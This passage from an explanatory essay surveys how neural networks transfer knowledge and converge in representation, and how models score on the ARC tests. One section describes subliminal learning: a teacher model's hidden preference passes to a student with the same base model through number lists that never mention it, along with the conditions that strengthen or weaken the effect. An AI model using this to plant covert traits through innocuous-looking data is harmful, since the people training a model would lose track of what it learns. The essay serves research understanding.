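In a further test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's tendency to underestimate how common 3s were, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits.

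One language model can learn from another by training on its text. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that hobbyists were already passing abilities from OpenAI's GPT-4 to versions of Meta's LLaMA by training them on text GPT-4 had written. The hobbyists had no access to GPT-4's weights.

Distillation passes on what the teacher network learned, often much faster than the student could learn it from the original data, so networks can transfer knowledge without a common internal code. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this isn't an exchange of concepts. The student does its own learning from shared data, which he had predicted AIs would find easier than exchanging concepts. It needs many examples and can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

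### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When teacher and student share a base model, distillation can pass on more than the outputs appear to contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned another copy of the base model on the rest. That copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

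The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. Suppose both start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights can't move against the direction of the teacher's change. Training the teacher to like owls slightly alters many of its weights and therefore many of its outputs, including the numbers it generates. A student that started out identical can reproduce those numbers by changing its weights in a similar way, whereas a network with a different internal code would have to make other changes, which needn't have anything to do with owls.

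Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 consists of two thin grids with 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as in the original grid. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

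Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number lists, then asked each one 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. One base model, Qwen, named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. Training it on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves raised this to 50.4% at LoRA rank 32, but the figure was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. Subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

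The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. The students had trained with a prompt that identified them as Qwen. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the rank-32 student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. Most of the learned preference seems to come from the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen". Applying the correction only at that word restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere except that word produced very little.

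Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in small digit-recognition networks trained without LoRA, so calling it an artefact of LoRA is too strong as a general description. The student learned to recognise digits by imitating teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits, on images of random noise, but only if it began with the same weights as the teacher. For language models, however, Nief and colleagues' results show that this is an unreliable way to transmit anything on purpose.

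The transmission isn't very precise either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express both the teacher's trait and others related to it, and that these traits form clusters. Training on the teacher's numbers may therefore shift several related preferences together.

Subliminal learning is more useful as evidence about networks' internal codes than as a way to teach them. Networks with a common origin can be so similar internally that lists of numbers affect them in the same way. Other networks usually need a message whose meaning both have learned.

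### Connecting two language models

Researchers have also connected the internal states of different language models, using a method similar to the one that connects an image encoder to a language model. This work comes closest to the exchange that the 2023 commenters thought impossible.

In *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024), Rachit Bansal and colleagues at Google kept two language models fixed and trained a small set of connections that let one draw on the other's middle layers. In one experiment, the first model had memorised the numbers assigned to a long list of made-up names, and the second could do arithmetic. Neither could solve sums in which the names replaced the numbers. After the connections were trained on sums that used only a fifth of the names, the combined system could solve most of these sums, including ones with names the connections had not been trained on. This largely answers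 the challenge about two transformers that know different facts, although the knowledge stayed in two models and the connections needed their own training.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for one model to pass its interpretation of a text to another without putting it into words. As a transformer processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a memory called a cache. Fu and colleagues trained a converter that translates the first model's cache into a form the second can use and combines it with the second model's own. The second model's answers to questions were about 3% to 5% more accurate than when the first model sent it a written message, and took about half the time.

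This is an exchange of thoughts more than of learning. The second model gets help with the current question, but its weights don't change, so it can't use the help again later. Each pair of models also needs its own converter. Yudkowsky was right that someone would have to design a language for sharing internal content, but training a converter takes far less work than he expected.

Language models already have a common language for facts about the world. Two models trained separately on English can explain things to each other in English, whatever their architectures. Yudkowsky thought that setting up a common language for the AI projects of 2008 would take "an immense amount of work". Neither man's argument in Hanson and Yudkowsky anticipated very well that networks would learn one from large amounts of human writing. Hanson expected AI to depend on large stores of shared knowledge, and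 admired Cyc, a project in which people entered facts by hand. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

Overall, Hanson's prediction about standards and sharing has held up better. The commenters' strongest point was that developers often trained new models from scratch, but this shows what developers found worthwhile, not what is possible. One commenter suggested that they did so because most language models are trained on much the same text, so each has little to gain from what another has learned.

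### What digital copies can do that brains cannot

Critics who make the shared-features claim assume that people pass on knowledge better than machines do. Since 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, has argued nearly the opposite. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging changes to their weights. People can't do this because each person's connections suit that person's own neurons, so the strength of a connection in one brain would be of no use in another.

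Developers routinely use this ability to train large networks. They put copies of the same network on many processors and give each copy different examples. Suppose two copies both have a weight of 0.40. Training on the first copy's examples would raise it by 0.03, and training on the second's would raise it by 0.01. The processors exchange and average these changes, and both copies set the weight to 0.42. The copies remain identical, and each has also learned from the other's examples.

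Hinton compares human teaching to distillation. A teacher produces sentences, and a student adjusts the connections in their brain until they could have produced similar ones. He estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. One update for a network with a billion weights takes about 16 billion bits, the equivalent of 160 million sentences. This exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, since many numbers in an update matter very little and a good sentence can save a student years of trial and error. Still, copies of a network can exchange details of a skill that no one could put into words.

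Copies of a network can pool what they learn only if they stay nearly identical. Wortsman and colleagues warn that fine-tuning with large steps can move two versions of a model into different low-error regions, and averaging their weights then no longer helps. Pooling also happens only during training, so a deployed copy that solves a problem for one user doesn't automatically improve the copy that serves another.

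Hinton's comparison weakens the shared-features claim even for people. They have a common brain design but can't directly exchange what they have learned, so they use language, demonstration and practice. Networks can also learn from each other's words and behaviour, and those with a common base can combine their weights. They don't need a common evolved design to pass on knowledge, although communication is easier if they have formed similar concepts, which separately trained networks may do without any exchange.

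## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same representations

The critics argue that people understand each other because evolution gave them a common design, which networks lack. But two networks that learn about the same world might form similar representations without a common design or any contact with each other. Researchers have looked for such similarities between different people's brains, and between networks with different architectures, goals and data.

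### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if one network learns only from pictures and another only from text, and that they converge toward a shared statistical model of the world behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like two shadows of the same events, and a network that models either one well enough should recover the structure of those events.

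Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks rules out more of the alternatives. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to find the best one, if a single best one exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size, which would stop large networks from using spare capacity to solve the same problem in needlessly different ways.

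They also worked out a simplified case mathematically. Some training methods teach a network to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best representation for this task makes the similarity between observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of moments, leads in 5%, and both in 2%. If dogs and leads were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5% of moments. The ratio of the actual rate to this expected rate is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the ratio is the same in the pictures and the descriptions, and a picture network and a text network will end up with the same similarities.

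Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. A description of an eclipse leaves out much of what a viewer sees, and it is hard to draw a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that two networks' representations can match only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. They also exempt systems built for one narrow task from their claim that representations converge, since such systems may do best with shortcuts specific to that task.

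### Measuring agreement by nearest neighbours

The numbers in two networks can't be compared directly because each network has its own code. Researchers instead compare which items each network treats as similar. Suppose two models represent each of five things by a single number:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Position in model B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 51 | 50 |
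| Nearest neighbour in A | Wolf | Dog | Wolf | Truck | Car |
| Nearest neighbour in B | Cat | Cat | Dog | Truck | Car |

Only the car and the truck have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but they place different animals closest together. Model B puts the vehicles much further from the animals than Model A does, but this doesn't affect the score because only the order of the distances matters.

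A score of 0.4 is only 0.15 above chance, because each item has four possible neighbours and unrelated models would agree a quarter of the time. With more items, researchers usually compare each item's k nearest neighbours and take the average share that the two models have in common. For n items, chance is then k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues first applied this measure to 78 image networks, which they grouped by performance on a varied set of visual tasks. The networks that did well on the most tasks were the most alike. To compare image networks with language models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to the image network and the captions to the language model, then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it tended to match the image networks. Language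 models that matched an image network more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest score between pictures and text was only about 0.16. That is about 16 times the chance level of 0.01, but it means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

### The Aristotelian reanalysis

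Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can appear more alike just because they are larger. Some measures of likeness compare all the similarities among the items at once. If two networks represent each item by a long list of numbers, and there are few items, even unrelated lists will partly match by chance. This chance match grows with the ratio of list length to number of items. In the comparison of pictures and text, each list had up to eight times as many numbers as there were items.

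Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances to produce a high score by luck.

The correction relies on shuffling. In the example with five items, there are 120 ways to assign model B's positions to the five names, and 44 of them agree with model A at least as well as the real assignment does. The score of 0.4 is therefore no evidence that the models are related. Gröger and colleagues likewise shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the score many times, and found the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

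(observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. To correct for depth, they repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers on each shuffled version.

They then reanalysed 204 pairs of image and language networks. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks.

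| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points fits the other after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend towards a common overall arrangement largely disappeared, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 remained. The trend in nearest neighbours survived, because chance agreement on this measure depends on the number of neighbours, not the size of the network. Networks came to agree on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations among things. They found the same pattern between video networks and language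 models, provided the video network was large enough.

### Agreement in larger collections

With only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection has just two pictures of cars, any competent network will pair them. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions, which include much closer matches. An image network might now pair a car with another photographed from the same angle, while a language model might pair the car's caption with one for a car of the same make.

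| Collection searched | Agreement on ten neighbours | Agreement on the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The lower scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million items. The test is also stricter on the large collection, where ten neighbours are a tiny fraction of the items rather than about 1%. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items in each collection, agreement between picture and text networks held steady. But when they compared two networks of the same kind, agreement on a fixed number of neighbours stayed stable as the collection grew, so the drop reflects a real difference between what networks learn from pictures and from text.

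Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Huh and colleagues had found that longer, more detailed captions increased agreement, but Koepke's team found that neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced agreement on fine details. In the original test with 1,024 items, agreement rose with stronger language models but levelled off among recent ones.

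This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis too. The local agreement that survived correction was measured in collections of about a thousand items, where an item's ten nearest neighbours may share little with it beyond a broad category. Gröger and colleagues showed that this agreement is real, but not that it extends to fine distinctions.

Scores also depend on the test items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained network and the data it receives, so the properties of networks alone are unlikely to explain why representations match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity appears for horses and for cows seen in the dark, it could stand for "horse" or for "horse or cow in the dark". Two networks could share such a pattern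 and score as similar, but the score wouldn't settle what the pattern represents. To find out, researchers would have to look at how each network uses it in a task.

### Translating between text models without paired examples

If two networks arrange the same things in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their representations without a dictionary. Someone with two unlabelled maps of a country, one of them rotated, could match the towns by comparing the distances between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent the meaning of a passage.

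They trained a translator, *vec2vec*, on embeddings of a million short passages from one model and a million different passages from another. The translator never saw the same passage in both codes. It converts each embedding into a common code and from there into the other model's code, and its training imposes four conditions:

1. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
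2. An embedding converted into the common code and back should be unchanged.
3. An embedding translated into the other model's code and back should also be unchanged.
4. Passages should be as similar to each other after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating a passage's embedding and checking whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings from the second model belonged to the same passage. The translator had trained on questions and encyclopedia text. Most results on new passages of this type were excellent, but accuracy often fell sharply on medical records.

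| Translation | Questions and encyclopedia text | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GTE to Granite | 95% | 94% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The two models in each row come from different base models. The table leaves out translations among GTE, E5 and Stella, which all come from versions of the language model BERT. Their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, probably because of their common ancestry, which also makes networks' weights easier to merge. Those pairs are therefore not evidence of convergence.

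The successful translations are strong evidence that text models share more than a few broad categories, since the translator usually found the exact passage among thousands. But Jha and colleagues tested the hypothesis only for networks with the same type of data and the same training goal, and the models in the table were all transformers trained on text. Training the translator was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. The weak scores on medical records may mean that the models differ more on specialised text, or only that a translator trained on encyclopedia text had not learned to translate representations of medical text.

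### What the proof assumes

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved that two networks of a very simple kind will learn the same representations, apart from rotation and scale. This holds for any two trained layers, even if the networks differ in depth and width.

It isn't obvious that separately trained networks should arrive at the same representations. Doubling the activity of a middle unit and halving its outgoing weight leaves a network's output the same but changes the similarities between its representations. Infinitely many sets of weights are therefore equally accurate, and almost none of them match another network's.

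The usual training method breaks the tie. Networks learn from small random batches of examples, in steps of a limited size. This makes them behave approximately as if they were minimising

average error + step size × average squared gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the error responds to small changes in the weights. Among the equally accurate solutions, training therefore favours those with small gradients. Ziyin and Chuang showed that in their networks all of these give the same representation. This explanation differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed, since the networks in the proof don't need many tasks, extra capacity or a simpler solution to the problem.

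The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The trained layers are linear, so each output is a weighted sum of inputs, without the further rule that lets ordinary networks learn complicated functions.
- Both networks receive the same information, although one may receive it in a scrambled form that could be exactly unscrambled.
- They learn the same answers, apart from random errors that have nothing to do with the input.
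- Training reaches the lowest possible value of the quantity above.

Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the perfect match. One is weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. Another is to give each network some information that the other lacks, as happens when one learns from pictures and the other from text. Rewriting the answers for one network also breaks the match, even if they still contain the same information. The proof shows that convergence is possible without a common design, but most of its assumptions don't hold for real networks.

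*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a more general analysis and also finds that convergence needs special conditions. It studies abstract world models, which use hidden states to predict what will follow each action. Two such models can make the same predictions without having even approximately the same internal structure. But if the models are linear, or if each action and its result completely determine the next state, then models that make nearly the same predictions have simplest forms with nearly the same structure. Both results need some further mathematical conditions.

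### A shared geometry across human brains

People's brains also use different codes, since no neuron in one person's brain corresponds exactly to a neuron in another's. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tested whether they could translate between brains the way *vec2vec* does between text models. They used scans of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times.

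A separate encoder for each person learned to give similar representations to scans from repeated viewings of the same photograph, which removed much of the noise. The next step was to look for a rotation that would line up one person's representations with another's, using photographs that only one of the two had seen. A rotation can't stretch or bend a set of representations, so it can line up two sets only if they already have nearly the same shape.

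They tested the translation on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that were not used in training. They translated one person's response to a photograph and checked whether the closest response in the other person was to the same photograph. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

| Method of comparing two people | Correct photograph |
|---|---|
| No translation | 0.7% |
| Convert both people's responses to a language model's code | 35% |
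| Convert both people's responses to an image network's code | 48% |
| Rotation found without shared photographs | 78% |
| The same, with all eight people fitted to one common code | 82% |
| Translation learned from shared photographs | 89% |

The result is striking because the method used no examples of two people looking at the same thing. But all the encoders had the same design and training goal, which may have made the representations more alike than the brain activity was. Finding the right photograph also doesn't require the whole arrangement to match, and the correlation between two people's tables of similarities averaged 0.63.

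The image network has no human genes, but its representations could still serve as an intermediate step between two human brains. Their score of 48% was lower than that of the code derived from the brains. When the researchers predicted each person's responses directly from a network, predictions from the best network identified the right photograph 51% of the time, but only 29% when the mapping was limited to a rotation.

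### Whether better language models match brains more closely

If networks and brains are both approaching one model of the world, improving a network should make it more like the brain. In vision, the comparisons with recorded neurons showed that improvements stopped doing this reliably. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models, mostly language models, with brain scans. The studies usually predicted the scans from weighted sums of the model's activity.

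Several of the studies found that larger models matched the brain better. In one, each doubling of model size improved the match by about the same amount. But larger models also provide more numbers for predicting brain activity, which could improve the match by itself. In another study, researchers subtracted what untrained models of the same design and size could predict, and the advantage of the larger models shrank or even reversed.

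Other studies found that more training soon stops improving the match. Models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a person hears by the early teens, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, and further gains in predicting text didn't improve the match. Training models to follow instructions improved it by 6% on average in one study, but made no significant difference in another that accounted for model size.

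López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis. It supports the view that language models and brains share some structure, since other studies in the review found matches that simple word features and prediction accuracy couldn't explain. But the evidence that models and brains keep converging as models improve is weaker.

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, tested convergence among 14 networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, using recordings of six people watching a television series. The networks whose representations captured more about general brain activity agreed more with networks from other families, but networks with more weights were not consistently better or more alike. The better networks also agreed more with language models given descriptions of the scenes, but only in the overall arrangement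 of their representations. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for pictures and text, where only agreement about neighbours survived. The difference may not mean much with so few networks and viewers, but it suggests that no single measure captures convergence for every type of data.

### A shared genome or a shared world

The eight people in the scanner all had human genes, but they had also grown up among similar objects and were looking at the same kind of photographs. The agreement between their brains could therefore come from shared genes, similar visual experience, or both. Networks are useful here because they can be given similar images but have no genes.

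For example, Huh and colleagues found that the distances between colour words in language models, which had never seen a colour, resembled the distances people perceive between colours. They found roughly the same arrangement when they calculated which colours tend to occur together in photographs. So a system can arrive at something like the human arrangement of colours without inheriting it.

But people wrote the text, designed cameras to record the light that human eyes can see, and chose what to photograph and describe. Human genes may therefore have influenced the networks indirectly, through the senses and interests of the people who made the data. Huh and colleagues raise the related concern that some convergence may come from researchers' preferences, because researchers often try to build systems that think like people.

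Genes clearly affect perception. Bosch and colleagues list colour blindness and perfect pitch among the innate differences between individuals. Experience matters too, as the Müller-Lyer illusion and the brain regions for Pokémon characters showed. The more important question for the critics' argument is how much two minds must agree in order to communicate. A colour-blind person and someone with ordinary vision arrange colours differently but can still talk to each other about traffic lights.

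The results suggest that learning about the same world is enough for networks to represent broad categories similarly, and that their representations are similar in much finer detail when they also learn from the same kind of data. Different people's brain representations are more similar to each other than a network's are to a person's, and the genome may contribute to this difference. But people also have similar bodies, goals and childhoods, any of which could explain it.

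### The Umwelt hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't see, and migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which comes from its senses, body, goals, surroundings and resources, and that two systems' representations will match to the extent that these overlap. For instance, a bat and a person may both represent a wall as solid because both have to avoid colliding with it.

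On this view, there is no single best model of the world for all systems to converge on. Sharp vision helps a hunting bird, but it takes energy and time to process. An animal that only has to notice an approaching predator may do better with blurry vision. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not represent the world as a person does.

They see the differences between species as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. If there is one best representation, they argue, departures from it should be random errors. The actual differences are systematic and useful to the animals. This is a good argument against the claim that every successful system converges, but Huh and colleagues claim convergence only for systems that handle many tasks and receive enough information. They can treat a bee as an exception because it is a specialist with limited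 senses.

The Umwelt hypothesis has the opposite weakness, in that it can be made to fit any result. Almost any two systems share some goals and surroundings and differ in others, so a supporter can explain any amount of agreement between their representations after the fact. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure how much two systems' goals and surroundings overlap, and then predict from that how closely their representations will agree.

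Some observations would still count for one hypothesis over the other:

| Test | Platonic hypothesis predicts | Umwelt hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Give networks with different senses more data and capacity | Agreement keeps rising, up to the limit of their shared information | Agreement levels off earlier if their goals differ |
| Train many networks for each of two broad goals | Remaining differences are mostly random | Networks with the same goal form a cluster |
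| Give general-purpose networks the same information but different goals | They converge as they improve | They stay apart in ways that suit their goals |

The levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues found fits the Umwelt hypothesis better, but it isn't decisive. Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so agreement may have stopped rising because it had reached the limit of the information that captions and pictures share. The last test avoids this problem. Ziyin and Chuang's proof hints at the result, since rewriting the answers for one network was enough to break the perfect match even though no information was lost. But they note that no experiment has yet confirmed this prediction, and their linear networks each learned only one task. A better test would train large networks on the same video and sound for several broad sets of goals, and check whether networks trained for different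 sets become more alike as they grow.

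## The ARC tests and the need for inborn knowledge

Networks can learn similar broad categories without sharing genes. Dealing with something unfamiliar may be harder, and some psychologists think people can do it only because they are born with certain knowledge about the world. If so, a network without that knowledge should do badly on new problems that people find easy. The ARC tests, a series of puzzles and games, provide such problems.

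### Core knowledge

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants start with a few systems of core knowledge, on which all later learning builds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes four:

- **Objects** hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents** have goals and pursue them efficiently. If one moving shape follows another, people see a chase.
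- **Number** covers small quantities, which infants can compare, add and subtract.
- **Space** covers distance, direction, and the difference between inside and outside.

In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and then put a second doll behind the screen as they watched. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer at one doll than at two, as if they had expected two.

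But a five-month-old has already had a lot of experience with objects. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes the core systems as innate "or early learned", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes core knowledge as typically acquired before the age of four. Critics of neural networks need the stronger claim that this knowledge is inborn.

Chollet points to signs of inherited knowledge in adults too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet thinks this is because evolution prepared people for navigation. Practice could also explain it, since people spend their lives looking for short routes and almost never look for long ones.

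### The case for building it in

Brenden Lake and colleagues made an influential case for giving machines similar starting points in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One example was Frostbite, a video game in which players build an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network trained for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn faster because they already understand physical objects and other agents, and that machines need this "start-up software" too. They left open how much of this understanding is innate in people.

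In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that machines should start with more built-in structure, including ways of representing objects, places and causes. He pointed out that AlphaZero's programmers had supplied the rules and a method of searching through possible moves, although the program had supposedly learned its games from nothing. He was right about AlphaZero, but a search method is much less specific than knowledge about objects, so the example doesn't show that machines need core knowledge.

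Chollet agreed with them in 2019, writing that general AI systems should "hard-code" the four core systems. He based this partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better on real problems only by making assumptions that suit the real world, so a learner needs some inductive bias. But the theorem doesn't show that this bias must concern objects or agents, or that a system couldn't acquire it in an earlier stage of learning.

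### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet wanted to measure intelligence separately from skill, because developers can give a system any particular skill by supplying enough knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

(skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

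If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed a hundred times as much prior knowledge and experience, that system is a hundredth as intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), had 1,000 puzzles made of grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle had a different rule, which the solver had to work out from a few solved examples (3.3 on average) and apply to a new grid. An answer counted only if every cell was right. Chollet avoided words, arrows and familiar pictures so that solvers would need only core knowledge.

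Here is a very simple puzzle of this type, with one-row grids and numbers in place of colours:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 0 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 3 3 5 |
| Example 2 | 0 4 0 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 4 5 0 |
| Example 3 | 5 0 0 0 6 0 | 5 6 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 5 0 0 2 2 | ? |

Most people will see 0 as empty space, 5 as a wall and the other numbers as a block that slides until it hits the wall, so the answer is 0 5 2 2 0 0. This solution uses all the main assumptions about objects: the block keeps its shape, doesn't disappear, and stops on contact.

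A solver without such assumptions has little basis for choosing among the million possible ways to fill a row of six cells with ten colours. The examples never show a wall in the second cell or a block of 2s, so a solver that tried to learn the right colour for each position would fail. Chollet expected machines without core knowledge to be at a "critical disadvantage" on this kind of task.

### Scores on the puzzles

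For years the results supported him. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of operations written by people. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, which now runs the tests. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

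Models improved on the ARC tests when developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on public ARC puzzles, so it had already seen the format.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that combine several rules. People take about five minutes on each, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. In the table, general models are those not built specifically for ARC, while competition entries are built for it and run on limited hardware.

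| Date | System | Type | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | General model | 3% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | Specially built | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | General model | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | General model | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | Specially built | 91.25% |

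The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the other general-model scores come from ARC Prize's report on 2025 and its current results page. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the latest competition result.

Some of this progress probably came from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when testers gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those same colours, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer could also have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. Each test puzzle would still be new, but its rule might closely resemble one the model had practised. Under Chollet's definition, that practice counts as experience and lowers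 the intelligence that a given score represents.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes this kind of preparation harder. It consists of short games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the controls do or how to win. The designers made the private games, which determine the official scores, different from the public ones.

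ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The scoring measures how quickly a player learns. For each completed level, the score is

(number of actions a typical successful person needed / number of actions the model needed)²,

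with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It would have got that score by completing just the first level, as efficiently as a person, in about one game out of 13.

Scores then rose within months, but they depended heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model can carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. The other setup, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

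| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter improves a model's memory but gives it no information about the games. People keep their memories between moves, so in this respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless holds that a future general intelligence should succeed in the standard setup, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies.

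In an early trial, researchers studied three public games and then wrote software that contained advice about the games. The software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the success on the first game was therefore due to the researchers' own knowledge.

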